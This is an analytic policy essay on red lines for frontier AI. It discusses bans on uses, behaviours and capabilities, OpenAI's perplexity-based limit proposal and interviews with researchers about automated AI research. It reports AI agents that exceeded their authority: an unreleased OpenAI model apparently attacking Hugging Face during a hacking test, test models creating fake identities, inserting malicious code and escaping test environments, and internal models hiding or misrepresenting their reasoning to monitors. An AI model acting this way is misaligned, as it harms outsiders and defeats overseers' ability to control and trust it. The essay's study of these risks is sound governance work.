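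An off switch is of little use to people who don't know that they should use it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Like Anthropic's testing accidents, the incident shows that outsiders can be harmed even when the deployer means well. It is also evidence that containment can fail at one of the companies best placed to provide it. Capability mattered too, because a weaker model with the same tendencies would probably not have gained access. But the victim noticed, and OpenAI eventually contained the agents, so the incident looks like a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so the incident is weaker evidence of how they would behave on an ordinary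 task, such as arranging a conference.

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5, and two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts also depend on how often and on what tasks the institute tested each model, so they don't prove that Mythos 5 is more inclined to misbehave. The attempts to create fake identities are worrying because a system trying to operate without its developer would need accounts that other people accept as genuine.

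Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have separately reported models escaping their test environments. Because several developers are affected, the escapes are difficult to blame on one company's carelessness. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), said developers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

This evidence all concerns agents that exceeded their authority. It is much weaker evidence about self-replication or resistance to shutdown, which would require a system to keep running after people had tried to stop it. Someone could accept premise 3 for current test environments and still reasonably doubt that any current system would survive a determined effort to switch it off.

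### A model held back for its behaviour

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported.

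OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical for its hacking ability but still released it to vetted customers in November. Vetting would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra safe, because even an honest customer would have received a model that sometimes ignored its limits.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe to release, whatever its customers intended, because of the model's propensity to exceed its limits. Regulators similarly order a recall of cars with faulty brakes without asking where each driver is going, and the manufacturer may sell the cars again once the brakes work. OpenAI could likewise retrain the model to respect its limits without reducing its capabilities. This undermines the assumption that a judgement independent of intent has to be a judgement of capability.

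Capability still matters because it affects how much harm a model can do when it ignores its instructions. A model that can barely write a working program wastes its owner's time, but one that can break into defended networks could harm people with no connection to it. A regulator could reasonably demand better behaviour from a more capable model, much as aviation authorities demand more of an airliner than of a glider.

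### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company that considers a model too dangerous to release can still let its own staff use it. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. A third group would reserve the most advanced models for internal use and give outsiders access through products for areas such as business, science and mathematics.

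The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know how many people "many" refers to. But their account fits the public record. The benefits are also considerable. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

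The developer's own computers may be the worst place to run a model when the risk is harm that no user intends. They hold the model's weights, the code that trains its successors and enormous computing power, all of which would be valuable to a system trying to escape control. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Internal use does keep a model away from criminals, and staff can watch a few thousand agents more closely than they can watch millions of customers.

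Unreleased models can also do a great deal of work inside the companies that build them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. The company was using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release.

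OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The reply didn't address internal use, although the framework OpenAI had published six days earlier covers research as well as release. Anthropic replied more directly that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The public evidence supports Anthropic's statement. Keeping a model internal reduces misuse, but it does little to prevent harm from a model that exceeds its authority unless the company also improves its containment.

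### Research that outruns its reviewers

Automated AI research could be dangerous even if every system did as it was told. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of these, 17 expected roughly the same progression, in which AI systems first speed up people's research, then handle parts of it under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles by themselves. One professor predicted that once AI systems can do this, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove it.

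Suppose a team of engineers can properly review 20 changes a week to the software that trains a company's models. Human researchers propose 15 a week, so the engineers keep up. Automated researchers then propose 300. The company can leave 280 waiting, or it can accept changes that no one understands. If some of those changes improve the next generation of automated researchers, the company may receive 400 proposals the following week.

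In this example no system disobeys anyone, so the objection that the danger lies in propensity is weaker. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. In 18, they said automated research would make other AI risks worse. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, although participants in 16 interviews raised doubts about explosive growth, including whether there would be enough computing power.

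Even so, the company in the example does the damage by accepting changes faster than its engineers can review them, not by having the ability to do research. A rule that every significant change must wait for a competent reviewer would deal with the problem. It would ban one use of the automated researchers, and the company could still use them to find better ways of monitoring models.

Such a rule is hard to enforce because a reviewer who approves 300 changes a week without reading them looks much the same on paper as one who reads them all. Participants at a 2025 conference on AI limits predicted that companies and governments would claim superficial human oversight was enough, and would cite national security. A limit on capability would be easier to enforce in that an inspector would not have to judge how carefully reviewers had read the changes, but harder in that the inspector would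 need a reliable test of research ability.

### Red lines for uses, behaviours and capabilities

That conference, the Athens Roundtable, grew partly out of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that several organisations launched before the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI applications, behaviours and capabilities. At the Roundtable, held in London that December, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what the limits should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sets out their ideas and notes that none of the specific proposals had unanimous agreement.

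The experts identified seven areas of unacceptable risk: large-scale manipulation and harm to children; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; autonomous control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice. The proposals in these areas include all three kinds of ban, often without distinguishing them. The table sorts some of them, along with proposals from elsewhere.

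| Proposed ban | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring people for their political beliefs | Athens participants | Use |
| Giving advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them, or to large financial services | Athens participants | Use |
| Encouraging users to harm themselves | Athens participants | Behaviour |
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval | Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Behaviour |
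| Updating its own weights in real time | Athens participants | Behaviour, or use if the developer built it to learn this way |
| Deploying a model with "superhuman persuasion" | Athens participants | Capability |
| Developing superintelligence | October 2025 statement | Capability |

A ban on a use governs the deployer's actions, so the deployer can comply without fully understanding the model. The most practical of the loss-of-control bans is therefore the proposal to deny models access to their own hosting hardware and to money. It would make self-replication and resistance to shutdown harder without anyone having to prove that a model would attempt either. The Roundtable's participants recognized that a capable model might still find a way around the restrictions, or persuade a person to do what it could not do itself.

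In a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, bans on behaviours address the danger most directly, but they are hard to apply before deployment because a model may behave well only during tests.

The Roundtable proposed two bans on steganography, which means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent, and their wording gives them very different scopes. When discussing loss of control, participants wanted to ban AI systems from using steganography to coordinate in secret. When discussing cyberattack, they wanted to ban the deployment of any model that "exhibits the capability". A model that can write a birthday poem whose first letters spell the recipient's name has a simple version of that capability. Read literally, the second proposal would ban the deployment of almost every good language model, while the first would still allow the poem.

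The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for the clearest capability ban. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, US Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing the technology, and a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban.

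Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. Banning it would spare the models people use today, which makes such a ban easier to accept than one on, say, expert programming. But nobody can test a model for superintelligence before building it. An enforceable ban would therefore have to stop developers at some earlier point, and whoever drafts it would have to choose a measurement to define that point.

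OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman favour continuing to build smarter AI, but also want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their stated aim of keeping people in control of the future could justify limiting even a system that always obeyed its owner, because the owner might gain enormous power over everyone else. Participants in six of Field and colleagues' interviews worried about such a concentration of power. This justification doesn't depend on the system misbehaving or escaping, so it avoids the weak point in the analogy with contagious weapons.

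### A limit based on prediction

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should compare models by how well they do this. He wants developers to agree on common limits that they will not cross until they reach a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

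His measure, perplexity, depends on the probability that a model gives to each token before seeing it. If the tokens that actually appear had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero, and worse predictions give higher scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and that skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell. This small change in the score accompanied a very large change in what the models can do. If the company uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

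A limit on perplexity would apply during training, before a model has a deployer whose intent could matter, and it would apply equally to well-behaved and badly behaved models. Pachocki wants the limit soon because he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, faster than safety work can follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), agrees that people need better ways to track progress and considers perplexity a good candidate.

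Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains, and several are acknowledged in the proposal itself. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence, which would make a limit hard to set. Most importantly, reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity.

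This last weakness matters a great deal for loss of control. According to Mills, reinforcement learning drives many recent gains, and it can also teach models to cheat for a higher reward, including by getting around safety restrictions. A developer could stop at the agreed perplexity and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable and worse behaved. Pachocki also proposes basing the limits on "other measurements", and the limits would have to rely heavily on these.

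The proposal also doesn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. One suggested milestone is a successor to current tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. This is a sensible choice because Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people watching. A temporary limit that ends when monitoring improves is also easier to defend than a permanent one, because it lasts only as long as the reason for it.

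### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues asked their participants directly about red lines for automated research. They invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed included seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The 40-to-60-minute interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The interviews provide useful arguments, but they don't reliably show what AI researchers in general believe, because the sample was not random and ten participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations.

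The participants were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which could be less than a ban.

One problem is how to define the red line. A forecasting researcher said that making a red line more concrete moves it further from the danger people worry about. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and the benchmark scores that are easy to measure may have little to do with it. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposed more than a year later, is a good example of such a measure. Participants also pointed out that self-improvement has no obvious starting point, since programmers have long used software to make other software run faster. The experts at the Athens Roundtable agreed that AI systems already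 help to improve AI systems, so any threshold would look arbitrary.

An arbitrary line can still be useful, as speed limits are, even though a driver going one mile an hour slower is hardly safer. The treaty on cluster munitions relies on a count of bomblets that only roughly tracks the harm its negotiators feared. A rough line would do less damage if the rule had a review date and used several measurements, which are harder to satisfy than one, whether by accident or by design.

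Enforcement is another problem. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. At present only a few companies can build frontier models, and they need huge data centres, so inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. The objection would be powerful if anyone with a laptop could build such a model. The Future Society reports proposals for computing providers to log large AI workloads and for independent testers to examine models before deployment. These measures will work less well if developers learn to train equally capable models with much less computing power. They also depend on both the United States and China taking part, which the Roundtable's participants thought would be difficult to secure.

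The participants also worried about lost benefits. One former company researcher argued that a red line set too early would hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless when governments needed it. A researcher at a leading company expected that AI might soon cross some of the proposed lines with little effect, in which case a ban would have harmed people by delaying progress. This objection has some support, because people have often been wrong about which AI abilities would matter. But, as with mass killing, a government can loosen a limit that proves too strict, whereas it may not get another chance with a system that people can no longer stop.

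Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research, to let outsiders see how they use unreleased models, and to keep people meaningfully in charge. According to the study's summary, almost all participants favoured measures of this kind, though only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Reporting would be useful for models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which do much of their work out of public view. In 2025, half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. When explaining why, they were twice as likely to mention competitive advantage as security, so a company's decision to keep a model internal may have little to do with safety.

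Transparency cannot replace a limit, because a report doesn't stop anything by itself. If a company disclosed that its automated researchers were making 300 changes a week but its engineers could review just 20, a regulator without the power to order a pause could only publish the figures.
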